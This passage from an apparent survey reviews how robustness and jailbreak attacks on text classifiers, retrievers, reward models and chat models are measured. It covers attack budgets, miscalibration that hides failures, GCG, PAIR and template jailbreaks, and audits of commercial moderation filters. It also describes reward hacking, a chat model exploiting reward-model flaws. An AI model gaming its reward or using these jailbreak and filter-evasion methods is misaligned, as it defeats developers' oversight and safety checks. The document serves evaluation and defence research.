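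The programs that produce the changes also differ. Otmakhova and colleagues made small edits and discarded texts that changed too much. Kostić and colleagues had a language model replace words throughout the question and the answer options. In one of their examples, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the name of Maslow's theory, so a student who knew the theory might hesitate too. They instructed the model to keep technical terms, but it did not always do so. Some of the 7.72 points may therefore reflect damaged questions. By contrast, Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have made the questions in *Brittlebench* more uniform, and so easier, when it paraphrased them.

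A profile therefore shows a developer what a single success rate does not, such as which kinds of change cause failures and whether another model would handle them better. But the designer decides which changes to include and how to produce and score them, and other choices could make the same model look strong where it had looked weak. The choice of dimensions also matters when someone reduces a profile to one figure. Six of RobTest's eleven tests alter characters, so a plain average would give character changes more than half the weight, even for a company whose customers dictate their messages.

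## Experiments with strong attackers and with realistic ones

A model can also get a good profile because the searches behind it were poor. When a test finds few failures, either the model has few or the test missed them. Suppose an attacker with a certain aim, access and budget could cause a valid failure on a share v of the test items, and the attack in the test finds a share d of those. If the attack also scores invalid successes on a further share s of the items, then

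measured success rate = v × d + s.

Developers want to know v. The checks by human readers and judges concerned s. Researchers who argue for strong attacks worry about d, because a weak attack can make d small without anyone noticing. Those who argue for realistic attacks worry about which attacker v describes, because v differs between a patient expert and an impatient troll.

### How overconfidence can hide failures

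Most attacks on classifiers, including TextFooler, use the model's confidence to guide their search. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed that confidence can fail as a guide even when the model makes exactly the same mistakes as before.

A classifier first gives each class i a raw score lᵢ, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

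P(class c) = exp(l_c / T) / [ sum over all classes i of exp(lᵢ / T) ].

T is the temperature, normally 1. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the temperature affects the model's confidence but never its answer. When a well-calibrated model's confidence is 90%, it is right about 90% of the time, and an extreme temperature breaks this match.

Suppose "positive" leads "negative" by 4 logits, and deleting a certain word narrows the lead to 3. At temperature T = 1, the confidence falls from 98.2% to 95.3%, which shows that the word matters. At T = 0.1, the leads become 40 and 30, and both confidences round to exactly 100% in 32-bit arithmetic, so the attack can no longer distinguish an important word from an irrelevant one. A very high temperature causes a similar problem by pushing every confidence towards 50%.

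Raina and colleagues tried this on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, which correctly classified 89.0% of short film reviews before any attack. The table shows its accuracy in per cent after four attacks. DDi-AT is a form of adversarial training, which trains a model on altered inputs to make it more robust.

| Model | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
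| Same model, made overconfident | 37.7 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Same model, after recalibration | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Trained with DDi-AT | 39.2 | 56.5 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| DDi-AT, after recalibration | 31.8 | 18.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |

Overconfidence cut TextFooler's success rate from 80% to 39% without changing the model's answers. In the formula above, v stayed the same and d fell by half.

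To recalibrate, the attacker uses some labelled texts to find the temperature at which the model's confidence best matches its accuracy. They run the attack on a copy of the model at that temperature, then try the resulting texts on the original. This requires access to the logits. For underconfident models, the team needed a slower method that searches directly for the temperature at which the attack does the most damage.

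Few developers would set an extreme temperature on purpose, but they can create the same problem by accident. DDi-AT, a training method from image research, seemed to triple DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler. Raina and colleagues traced the effect to a step that rescales the gradients during training. Adding only this step to ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, gave an apparent accuracy of 47.2%, which fell to 18.8% after recalibration.

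They also found that training at a temperature of 200 raised the recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%, while lowering accuracy on unaltered reviews by about one point. A developer looking at uncorrected scores could not have distinguished this modest real gain from the much larger illusory ones.

This is a strong argument for putting effort into attacks, though it doesn't count against every simple test. RobTest's rule-based setting ignores the model's confidence, so it would give the same score at any temperature, although the score-based setting could give a misleading score. Another of the study's results seems to conflict with the idea that one attack measures few abilities. The best training temperature was similar for all four attacks, so a developer could have tuned it with any one of them. The experiments covered only BERT-type classifiers, and Raina and colleagues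 left chat models for later work.

### Small budgets exaggerate defences

An attack can also miss failures because it stops too early. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied this in models that score texts. These include retrievers and rerankers, which search engines use to find and sort passages, and reward models, which developers use to rate a chat model's answers during training. An attack on these models succeeds if an irrelevant passage comes first in the search results, or if the worse of two answers gets the higher score, so no judge has to interpret the result.

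The team trained a retriever to resist simple edits to characters and words, then attacked it with the same kind of edits. At each step, the attack keeps the most promising versions of a passage and makes several variants of each. With the smaller budget, it kept 8 versions, made 8 variants of each and ran for up to 128 steps, which allows about 8,000 candidates. The larger budget of 16 versions, 16 variants of each and 512 steps allows about 131,000.

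| Retriever | Success rate, smaller budget (%) | Success rate, larger budget (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 72.2 | 99.7 |
| Adversarial training | 9.3 | 78.0 |

Training seems to prevent 87% of the successes with the smaller budget, but it prevents only 22% with the larger one. Running only the first test would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

The success rate at the larger budget also doesn't show how much training slowed the attack. The attack took 263 steps on average against the trained retriever and 63 against the ordinary one, counting each failed attack as 512. Training therefore made the attack take about four times as many steps, even though it seldom stopped an attacker with the larger budget. For this reason, Tamber and colleagues report the number of steps alongside the success rate.

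The budget can also reverse rankings of jailbreaks, as in the earlier examples and in *Fair ASR* (2026). One remedy, from Feng and colleagues, is to fix the success rate and report the predicted number of attempts needed to reach it. Two attacks may each succeed on 60% of requests within 100 attempts but differ in a, the parameter in Feng and colleagues' rule that governs how fast success grows. The attack with a = 0.4 would need 3,200 attempts to reach 90%, and the one with a = 0.2 would need about 102,000.

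Testing with a larger attack budget is not always more useful to a practitioner. In one of Tamber's examples, a passage about trees ranked first for a question about caffeine after 407 edits. By then its second half consisted largely of garbled repetitions such as "nutural nutural", which a search company could easily filter out. An advertiser could instead insert an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage, which requires no search for effective edits. When the researchers did this, the ordinary retriever scored the passage higher than before 31% of the time.

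Training against one of these threats gave little protection against the other, and sometimes made the model more vulnerable to it. In rerankers, training on inserted sentences cut the success of insertions from 21.1% to 0.2%, but the success of character and word edits rose slightly, from 94.2% to 96.2%. Training on edits cut the success of edits to 75.6%, but the success of insertions rose to 23.0%. Searching longer with one kind of change therefore can't replace testing the other.

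Reward models can realistically face powerful search even without a hostile person. During training, a chat model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and over many rounds this can exploit the reward model's flaws, which researchers call reward hacking. Tamber and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters twice, once with an ordinary reward model and once with one hardened against several kinds of attack. Another model judged the answers from training with the hardened reward model better 46.3% of the time and the others better 42.6% of the time, with the rest ties. With a tighter limit on how far training could change the Llama model, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. These gains are small but statistically significant. They suggest that attacks producing gibberish can help developers find weaknesses that matter in ordinary training, though the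 experiment doesn't show which part of the hardening helped.

### Counting computation instead of attempts

Because one attempt can take much more computation than another, *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The idea comes from cryptography, where a system's work factor is the computation needed to break it.

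Their estimate for running a model is

operations ≈ 2 × N × L,

where N is its number of parameters and L the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes. They add up the cost of the target model, any gradients, any second model that helps the attacker, and the judge. For each limit on the number of steps, they plot the average computation spent per request against the share of requests broken. From this curve they read off the computation at which the attack first breaks half the requests. They also report an "average efficiency", meant as risk gained per unit of computation. (The printed formula divides the area under the curve by the total computation, which gives the curve's average height instead, so the first measure is easier to interpret.)

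They tested ten models of up to 8 billion parameters on 200 requests from HarmBench, with ten random seeds and at most ten steps per request. GCG is the gradient-based attack described earlier. In PAIR, a second model rewrites the request after each failure. JailBroken picks from ready-made templates. In the table, "cost" is the computation needed to break half the requests, in trillions of operations, and "rate" is the success rate within ten steps, in per cent. A dash means the attack never broke half the requests.

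| Model | GCG cost | GCG rate | PAIR cost | PAIR rate | JailBroken cost | JailBroken rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, trained on example answers | – | 31 | – | 42 | 52.4 | 50 |
| Tulu 3, then on preferences | 521.2 | 52 | 79.9 | 75 | 40.9 | 67 |
| Tulu 3, final stage | 503.6 | 54 | 72.4 | 79 | 25.7 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 99 | 15.5 | 99 | 8.2 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 73 | 38.9 | 97 | 22.8 | 94 |
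| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | – | 36 | 31.3 | 98 | 21.2 | 86 |
| Qwen3, same size, extra safety training | 189.0 | 67 | 44.8 | 75 | 24.5 | 83 |

The open model Tulu 3 became easier to break in the later stages of its training, and the ordinary success rates show this as well as the attack costs do. This is useful for developers to know because people normally deploy the final version.

Extra safety training made Qwen3 more resistant to PAIR and hardly changed the result for templates, but GCG's success rate nearly doubled. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used only natural-language attacks, unlike the odd strings that GCG produces. This would explain why the training didn't help against GCG better than it explains why the model became more vulnerable. A developer would have approved the new version after testing with PAIR alone but rejected it after testing with GCG alone.

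Ehghaghi and colleagues also conclude that size protects a model well against GCG but poorly against templates. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the compute needed for GCG rose twentyfold, while the compute needed for the templates rose less than threefold. Part of this difference comes from how they count compute. Each step of GCG runs the target model more than a hundred times, so a model with about 15 times the parameters takes far more compute to attack even if it is no harder to fool. In the template attack on the smallest model, most of the compute goes to the judge, which has 16 times as many parameters as the target. A person who reads the answers themselves would avoid nearly all of that compute.

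The attacks also take little computing time in absolute terms. Running GCG on 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor, or at most three minutes per request. Templates and PAIR took less than 20 seconds. A cryptographic work factor protects a system by requiring more computation than any attacker can perform, whereas three minutes of computing won't deter anyone with access to the hardware.

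Ten steps is a small budget for GCG, which ran for 500 in the comparison with random settings described earlier, so the dashes in the table don't show that those models are safe from it. The retriever's results at two budgets also suggest this. Some of the PAIR successes are doubtful because the judge saw the rewritten request instead of the original. In an example from the paper, the original request was for help downloading from a pirate site undetected. By the tenth step it had become a question about sharing open-source software, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success.

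None of the three attacks was tailored to a particular defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Milad Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks, which are tailored in this way, broke 12 published defences for chat models. These attacks had success rates above 90%, whereas the original tests had found rates near zero.

### Published attacks on security tasks

Strong attacks have thus exposed many false claims of safety. In a 2022 paper, Chen and colleagues tested whether attacks with high published success rates are also dangerous in practice. They assembled a collection called Advbench, with two datasets for each of five tasks: detecting unreliable news, fake reviews, abuse, spam and sensitive information. A later set of harmful requests for chat models has almost the same name. The targets were BERT classifiers, one trained for each dataset, with accuracies between 92.1% and 99.7%.

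Chen and colleagues compared five published attacks with ROCKET, their own simple attack, which imitates what ordinary users do to get past filters. The attacks had access only to the classifier's decisions. HSOL is a set of tweets, and SpamAssassin and Enron are collections of email. To measure validity, three annotators rated whether the abusive meaning had survived, from 0 (lost) to 2 (fully preserved). They rated samples from both abuse datasets together, so the validity scores in the last column are not for HSOL alone.

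| Attack | SpamAssassin, success (%) | Enron, success (%) | HSOL, success (%) | HSOL, average queries | Validity on abuse (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10.4 | 78.5 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 107.2 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.2 | 1.4 | 56.8 | 139.1 | 0.35 |
| SememePSO (word swaps) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 66.9 | 233.1 | 0.69 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 | 21.7 | 1.03 |
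| ROCKET | 1.1 | 6.5 | 72.4 | 18.5 | 1.98 |

TextFooler, which had done so well on film reviews, almost never got a spam email past the filter, partly because it no longer had access to the confidence scores it was designed to use. But the task matters too, because BERT-Attack, with the same restricted access, succeeded on more than 90% of the texts in both datasets of sensitive information.

These rates are low because the attacks were bad at finding failures under those conditions, so they don't show that the spam filters were safe. On the Enron emails, ROCKET succeeded more than four times as often as the best published attack and used 57 queries instead of nearly 3,000.

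On abuse detection, BERT-Attack had a much higher success rate than TextFooler, consistent with the published results on most of the original benchmarks. But its validity was 0.35, meaning that most of its altered messages were no longer abusive, so the attacker would have sent something harmless past the filter. ROCKET succeeded more often than BERT-Attack, kept nearly all of the abuse and needed about an eighth of the queries. DeepWordBug had an even higher success rate than ROCKET, but its messages were much less likely to remain abusive.

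On satirical news, however, BERT-Attack did better than ROCKET, with 30.6% against 4.4%, although it needed about 5,100 queries per text. Chen and colleagues also adjusted ROCKET's settings for each task according to how well the attack worked, which gave it an advantage. ROCKET's realism is also limited, since its altered tweets differed from the originals by over 1,000 characters on average, and an ordinary post on Twitter allowed only 280. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single type of target model, so the attacks might rank differently against other classifiers.

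Chen and colleagues then tested one of the best available defences, which replaces unusually rare words with common ones. On HSOL, it restored the correct answer for 85% of TextFooler's successful texts and 88% of PWWS's, but only 13% of ROCKET's and 1% of DeepWordBug's. A company that chose this defence for its results against synonym attacks would have had little protection against the misspellings that people actually use.

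### Training against one attack and facing another

Developers might accept unrealistic attacks as a testing tool if training on the examples they generate also protected models against realistic attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does for text, network traffic and malicious software in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Training on unrealistic examples would save time, since realistic ones usually take longer to generate. For text, the unrealistic attack DeepWordBug needed 0.15 seconds per example, while the realistic attack TextFooler needed 0.7.

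In their text experiments, Dyrmishi and colleagues call synonym swaps realistic and character edits unrealistic, the opposite of how Chen and colleagues use the words. They reason that synonym swaps preserve meaning and grammar, while a spelling checker can catch edits such as "pKorly". In their test, a proofreading program eliminated 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7.3% of TextFooler's. This is good evidence that character edits are easy to block, but people who want to evade a filter still use them. The human checks also showed that TextFooler's synonym swaps often fail to preserve meaning.

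The researchers trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on ordinary texts and then on the output of one of the two attacks. The table gives its accuracy in per cent under each attack.

| Dataset | Training examples | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Ordinary only | 5.5 | 12.2 |
| | DeepWordBug | 9.3 | 19.6 |
| | TextFooler | 17.7 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets | Ordinary only | 11.6 | 18.5 |
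| | DeepWordBug | 19.2 | 28.0 |
| | TextFooler | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| News articles | Ordinary only | 16.1 | 32.4 |
| | DeepWordBug | 17.3 | 39.9 |
| | TextFooler | 26.1 | 45.7 |

Training on DeepWordBug's character edits gave some protection against synonym swaps, but only about an eighth to a little over half as much as training on TextFooler's examples. Training on TextFooler's examples also protected well against PWWS, which also swaps synonyms. Using four times as many DeepWordBug examples brought no further improvement. In the model's internal representations, the two attacks pushed texts in similar directions, but TextFooler's examples were more widely spread, which may be why DeepWordBug's gave only partial protection.

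Raina and colleagues found a similar pattern with DeBERTa. Training on DeepWordBug's examples raised its accuracy under that attack from 20.1% to 37.4%, but under TextFooler only from 17.8% to 22.4%. The text experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues don't include the reverse case, in which a model is trained on synonym swaps and then encounters misspellings. This case is more likely if Chen and colleagues are right about real attackers, and the poor results of their synonym-based defence are not encouraging.

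The answer was different in other fields. For network traffic, training on unrealistic examples stopped the realistic attack completely, but for malware it brought little or no benefit. Whether an unrealistic attack is useful for training therefore has to be tested in each case.

### When a higher success rate is information about the model

If a new attack on the same model, with the same aim, access and budget, finds valid failures that earlier attacks missed, the developer learns something about the model from the higher success rate. The model already had those failures, so v must be at least as high as the new valid rate. For example, recalibrating the search against an overconfident classifier can expose such failures. If the rate rose because of a looser filter, a more lenient judge, or queries that the attacker in question could never make, the developer has learned about the attack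 but nothing new about the danger from that attacker.

Differences between models need more careful interpretation, because the same attack may be better at finding failures in one model than in another. The best check is to put extra effort into attacking the model that looks more robust. When Raina and colleagues did this, the apparent advantage of the overconfident model vanished. The trained retriever's advantage shrank but did not disappear, so at least some of it was real.

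The meaning of a success rate also depends on how strong the attacker was. An expert with full access and unlimited attempts can do anything an outsider can do in twenty attempts without confidence scores. So if a weak attacker has a high valid success rate, as ROCKET does on abuse, stronger attackers should succeed too, and if a very strong attacker has a low rate, weaker ones should do no better. The other two results don't settle whether a system is at risk in practice. A weak attack that fails may just be a bad attack, and a strong attack that succeeds, which is usually the source of record success rates in attack papers, may be beyond anyone likely to try it.

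This reasoning works only if the strong attack includes the weak attacker's methods. TextFooler can make hundreds of queries and read the model's confidence after each one, but it never misspells a word.

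## Tests and observations of deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, researchers attacked models they had trained or downloaded themselves. A commercial product is harder to study. Outsiders can send it texts and read its answers, but they usually can't see the model, its training data or what other customers send it, and the company can replace the model without telling anyone. But practitioners want to know what goes wrong in use, and tests of such products come closest to showing that.

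### Checklists for commercial sentiment services

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, the method behind the checklist tests that Gupta and colleagues later ran on 19 models. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as vocabulary, negation and coping with typos, and whose columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple items with known answers. A sentiment model should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
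- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer alone, such as replacing San Jose with Denver in a tweet about an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. If adding "You are lame" to a tweet makes its score more positive, the model fails.

Typical attacks on classifiers resemble invariance tests, but an attack searches for the most damaging change, while CheckList makes its changes without using the model's responses. To produce many test items quickly, testers write templates with blanks and have a language model suggest words to fill them.

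In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon and compared them with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. The table gives some of the failure rates in per cent.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 7.2 |
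| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| Random web address or user name added | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 7.4 |
| Place name changed | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| Criticism added, but the score rises | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 13.2 |

All three services changed their answers more often in response to a different place name than to a typo. This matters even when nobody is attacking a sentiment service, because customers complain about flights to many cities. A synonym attack would not have found the problem, because city names such as Denver and San Jose are not synonyms.

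The failure rates near 100% are harder to interpret because they come from sentences that the researchers built from a template, and nobody knows how many real tweets follow that pattern. BERT failed 84.8% of the items with a negation at the end, yet it correctly classified 91.5% of the film-review sentences containing a negation. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can do well on ordinary test sets while lacking an ability. It also means that a model can fail a template almost every time and still handle most of the negations that people write.

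To see whether CheckList would help people who already tested their product thoroughly, the researchers invited the team behind Microsoft's service to a five-hour session. The team thought of about 30 tests, and the researchers helped them build about 20. The tests revealed many faults unknown to the team, including some in abilities, such as negation, that it already benchmarked. The team planned to fix the faults and adopt CheckList. This is encouraging, but Ribeiro also worked for Microsoft, and the paper does not give the number of faults found or later fixed.

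A second study did count faults. Eighteen people with NLP experience, eight from industry and ten from universities, spent two hours testing a BERT model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked unaided, six received CheckList's list of abilities, and six received both the list and the template tools. The table gives averages per person.

| | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
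|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Items per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults rated worth fixing, or worse | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list alone accounts for most of the improvement. Templates multiplied the number of items by forty but added less than one fault per person. With six people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Knowing what to test seems to have mattered more than testing many items. The participants rated the faults themselves, although someone who had written no tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

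This study gives more direct evidence about what practitioners learn than Chen and colleagues had for their robustness profiles. It shows that working from a list of abilities is better than relying on intuition, but it can't show whether the list is better than an automated attack, because no participant used one.

### What a company's own data can reveal

*Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) combines four kinds of test in one toolkit: subsets of existing data, altered texts, separate test sets and automated attacks. The researchers tried it in a three-hour video call with one member of the team behind Salesforce's Einstein sentiment service. One of the researchers operated the toolkit, and the session included every kind of test except attacks.

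The team was mainly worried about bias, but Einstein did no worse than its average on texts containing any of nine identity-related words. Its performance fell by up to 18% on some topics ("18%+" in the paper's summary), compared with 6% on simulated typing errors and paraphrases and 5% on a public dataset. The worst weakness was therefore in ordinary, unaltered messages. The team could find this weakness only because it had labelled texts like those its customers send.

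Einstein's performance fell noticeably on 12 of the 172 subsets examined. With so many subsets, some low scores are expected by chance. Even if a model were equally good on all of them, a one-sided significance test at the usual 5% level would flag about nine. A team that finds a weak topic this way should check it on fresh texts before retraining the model.

Goel and colleagues also tested commercial systems for entity linking, which connects each name in a text to the right Wikipedia article. In "She drove a Lincoln to Lincoln", the first "Lincoln" refers to a car maker and the second to a city in Nebraska. On sentences from Wikipedia, the best research system beat the best commercial one, Microsoft's, by 12 points. On a second dataset, a simple rule that always picks the most popular candidate beat Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Amazon's service only finds names, so the researchers added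 their own rule for linking them. The commercial systems were weak on rare names, a weakness a company can find by testing on subsets of its data without altering any text.

Subsets are less useful for finding the cause of a weakness. Google's score was 54.1% on sentences with all names capitalised and 38.2% on sentences with none capitalised. The two groups contain different sentences, so they may also differ in other ways. Removing the capitals from the names in the first group and retesting would show how much of the gap comes from capitalisation alone.

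### Hate-speech filters and two kinds of error

Companies use filters to find hate speech in comments on their websites. A filter can miss hate speech or block innocent users. Attack research has mostly studied the first error, because it is the one abusive users want to cause.

To build the hate speech checklist *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems punish people who quote abuse to object to it. The checklist has 29 tests with 3,728 short items. Eighteen of the tests cover kinds of hate, and 11 cover harmless texts that resemble hate. For every item, at least four of five trained annotators agreed with the label.

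The researchers tried it on two commercial filters: Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and SiftNinja, from the company Two Hat. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Kind of text | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Hate with neighbouring letters swapped | Hateful | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Hate with spaces between letters | Hateful | 74.0 | 22.5 |
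| Neutral mentions of a group | Not hateful | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself | Not hateful | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Objections that quote hate | Not hateful | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Not hateful | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| All hateful items | Hateful | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless items | Not hateful | 48.2 | 86.6 |

An attack success rate would be a poor measure of either filter. For SiftNinja, it would leave out the 91% of hateful items that get through without an attack, so the rate could be low even though the filter stops few hateful items. For Perspective, an attack with typos would reveal a moderate weakness but miss the much larger problem that the filter blocks harmless texts.

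Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on HateCheck shows only the absence of one weakness. The items are short English sentences, mostly from templates, and the overall scores depend on how many items each test contains. The balance of errors depends on the threshold, the score above which a customer treats a text as hateful. The researchers set Perspective's threshold at 50%, and a higher one would have blocked fewer harmless texts but let more hateful ones through.

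Newer kinds of model still misclassify objections that quote hate speech. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports HateCheck results for three open language models given written definitions of hate speech. Averaged over the definitions, the models misclassified between 77% and 94% of these objections.

### An audit of five moderation services

HateCheck shows which abilities a filter lacks, but a customer also needs error rates on text that wasn't written to test filters. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They used four collections of text, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless items. The table gives percentage error rates on long online comments, where the hate is mostly explicit, and on a collection of posts focused on implied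 hate and stereotypes.

| Service | Comments: harmless texts flagged | Comments: hateful texts missed | Implied hate: harmless texts flagged | Implied hate: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 | 8.1 | 12.9 | 25.1 |
| Google | 58.4 | 1.8 | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 53.4 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 42.0 |
| Perspective | 3.3 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 55.0 |

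Google's service missed the fewest hateful comments, so a customer who looked only at that measure would choose it, but it wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless comments. In one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, it labelled 385 as toxic. Perspective's low false-alarm rate on comments may make it look more accurate than it is, because its developer, Jigsaw, also published that collection of comments.

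To find out what triggered false alarms, the team replaced words for dominant groups with words for minorities and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. The word "gay" raised the hate score, which runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.24. This is a perturbation test, but the failure it detects is a filter blocking ordinary people who mention their identity.

The researchers also examined about 2,000 errors by hand. Implied hate made up between 19% and 28% of the causes they recorded for missed hate, depending on the service, and unusual spelling at most 3%. This suggests that, on texts like these, a developer would gain more from work on implied hate than from work on typos. The collections may contain few posts by people trying to evade a filter, so the figures don't show how well misspelling works for that purpose. Between 7% and 12% of the causes recorded for missed hate were doubtful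 labels, where the researchers judged that the text wasn't hateful after all, so checking validity matters here as well.

The threshold is the easiest thing for a customer to change. On a set of partly machine-written texts with implied hate, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful items and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Yet it gave a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught far more hate. On another collection, Perspective flagged 42.3% of the harmless texts, and a higher threshold would be better there. Because no single threshold suits both collections, customers need to choose one using labelled texts from their own site. The audit criticises most of the providers for giving little guidance on how to do this.

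### Can a customer correct the filter?

Newer moderation systems are often language models that receive the site's rules as part of the prompt. In principle, a customer who finds an error can correct it by rewriting the rule. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. For each post, at least five members of the community the slur targets had judged whether the writer was using it in a reclaimed or derogatory way.

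The audit covered four general-purpose models, four moderation systems and Perspective. Most were a generation or more behind current models. Their agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was between −0.10 and 0.30. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts, and only two systems did better, both after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. AllenAI's WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because its developers built it to check requests to chatbots.

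Adding an explanation of reclaimed slurs helped some systems and harmed others. After the researchers added a statement to the rules for Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language doesn't break them, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute this to a general drop in the scores it gives to posts, which also makes it more likely to miss real abuse. But the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts as for derogatory ones, so the system may have become slightly better at distinguishing them. With Meta's Llama 3, most of the changed answers went from right to wrong. The researchers couldn't change the rules for two of the moderation systems, WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3, so a customer who found that either one mishandled reclaimed slurs could do little except switch to another product.

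A system sold for moderation may not be the best replacement. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested a newer Llama Guard model under the rules of the social network Bluesky. Adding those rules to the prompt improved its results, but it still did worse than the general-purpose model Meta had developed it from.

### What people actually post

About half of the texts in the collections used for the audits were hateful, but the share on a real platform is far smaller. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) started from all 375 million public tweets of one day in September 2022, before Twitter changed owners and became X. Native speakers of eight languages labelled a representative sample of 540,000 tweets, and on average 0.29% were hateful.

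This changes the meaning of an error rate. If π is the share of posts that are hateful, h the share of hateful posts that the filter flags, and f the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags, then

precision = (h × π) / [h × π + f × (1 − π)].

In the table above, Perspective's rates on comments are h = 0.791 and f = 0.033. If half of all posts are hateful, 96% of its flags are correct. If 0.29% are hateful, a million posts contain 2,900 hateful ones. The filter flags about 2,300 of them along with 32,900 harmless posts, so only about one flag in fifteen is correct. With the same error rates, the filter looks excellent on a balanced test set but unusable for automatic deletion on a platform like Twitter.

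This calculation uses error rates from a different kind of text, but measurements on real tweets support the same conclusion. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which the best available filter for a language both caught most hate and was usually right when it flagged a tweet. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, caught much of the hate but was wrong about most of the tweets it flagged. Many false alarms were crude or aggressive tweets that attacked no protected group. Such tweets are much more common on a real platform than in a test set.

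The filters were more useful for deciding what people should read first. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Out of a million tweets, reviewers would have to read 32,000 to find about 1,450 hateful ones, which is a lot of work but possible. In a simulation using the number of moderators that platforms had reported, this approach prevented 24.5% of users' engagement with hate. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's yearly revenue.

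Five months after the sample, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to disappear than others, and violent ones were no more likely to. Someone who can post open abuse with an 80% chance that it stays up has little reason to disguise it. On such a platform, a filter's success rate against clever misspellings is a poor measure of how much abuse users see. The rate would matter more once the platform began to remove open abuse reliably, because people would then have a reason to evade the filter.

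### When the product changes after the test

Perspective also shows how quickly a test can go out of date. It handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, and Jigsaw is closing it at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw retrained the model several times without version numbers or a public list of changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, cutting the number labelled toxic by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a benchmark that relied on Perspective's scores.

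A customer who kept the same threshold after the update would have been running a different filter. Repeating a fixed test every week would reveal such a change, even if the test were too small to measure error rates precisely.

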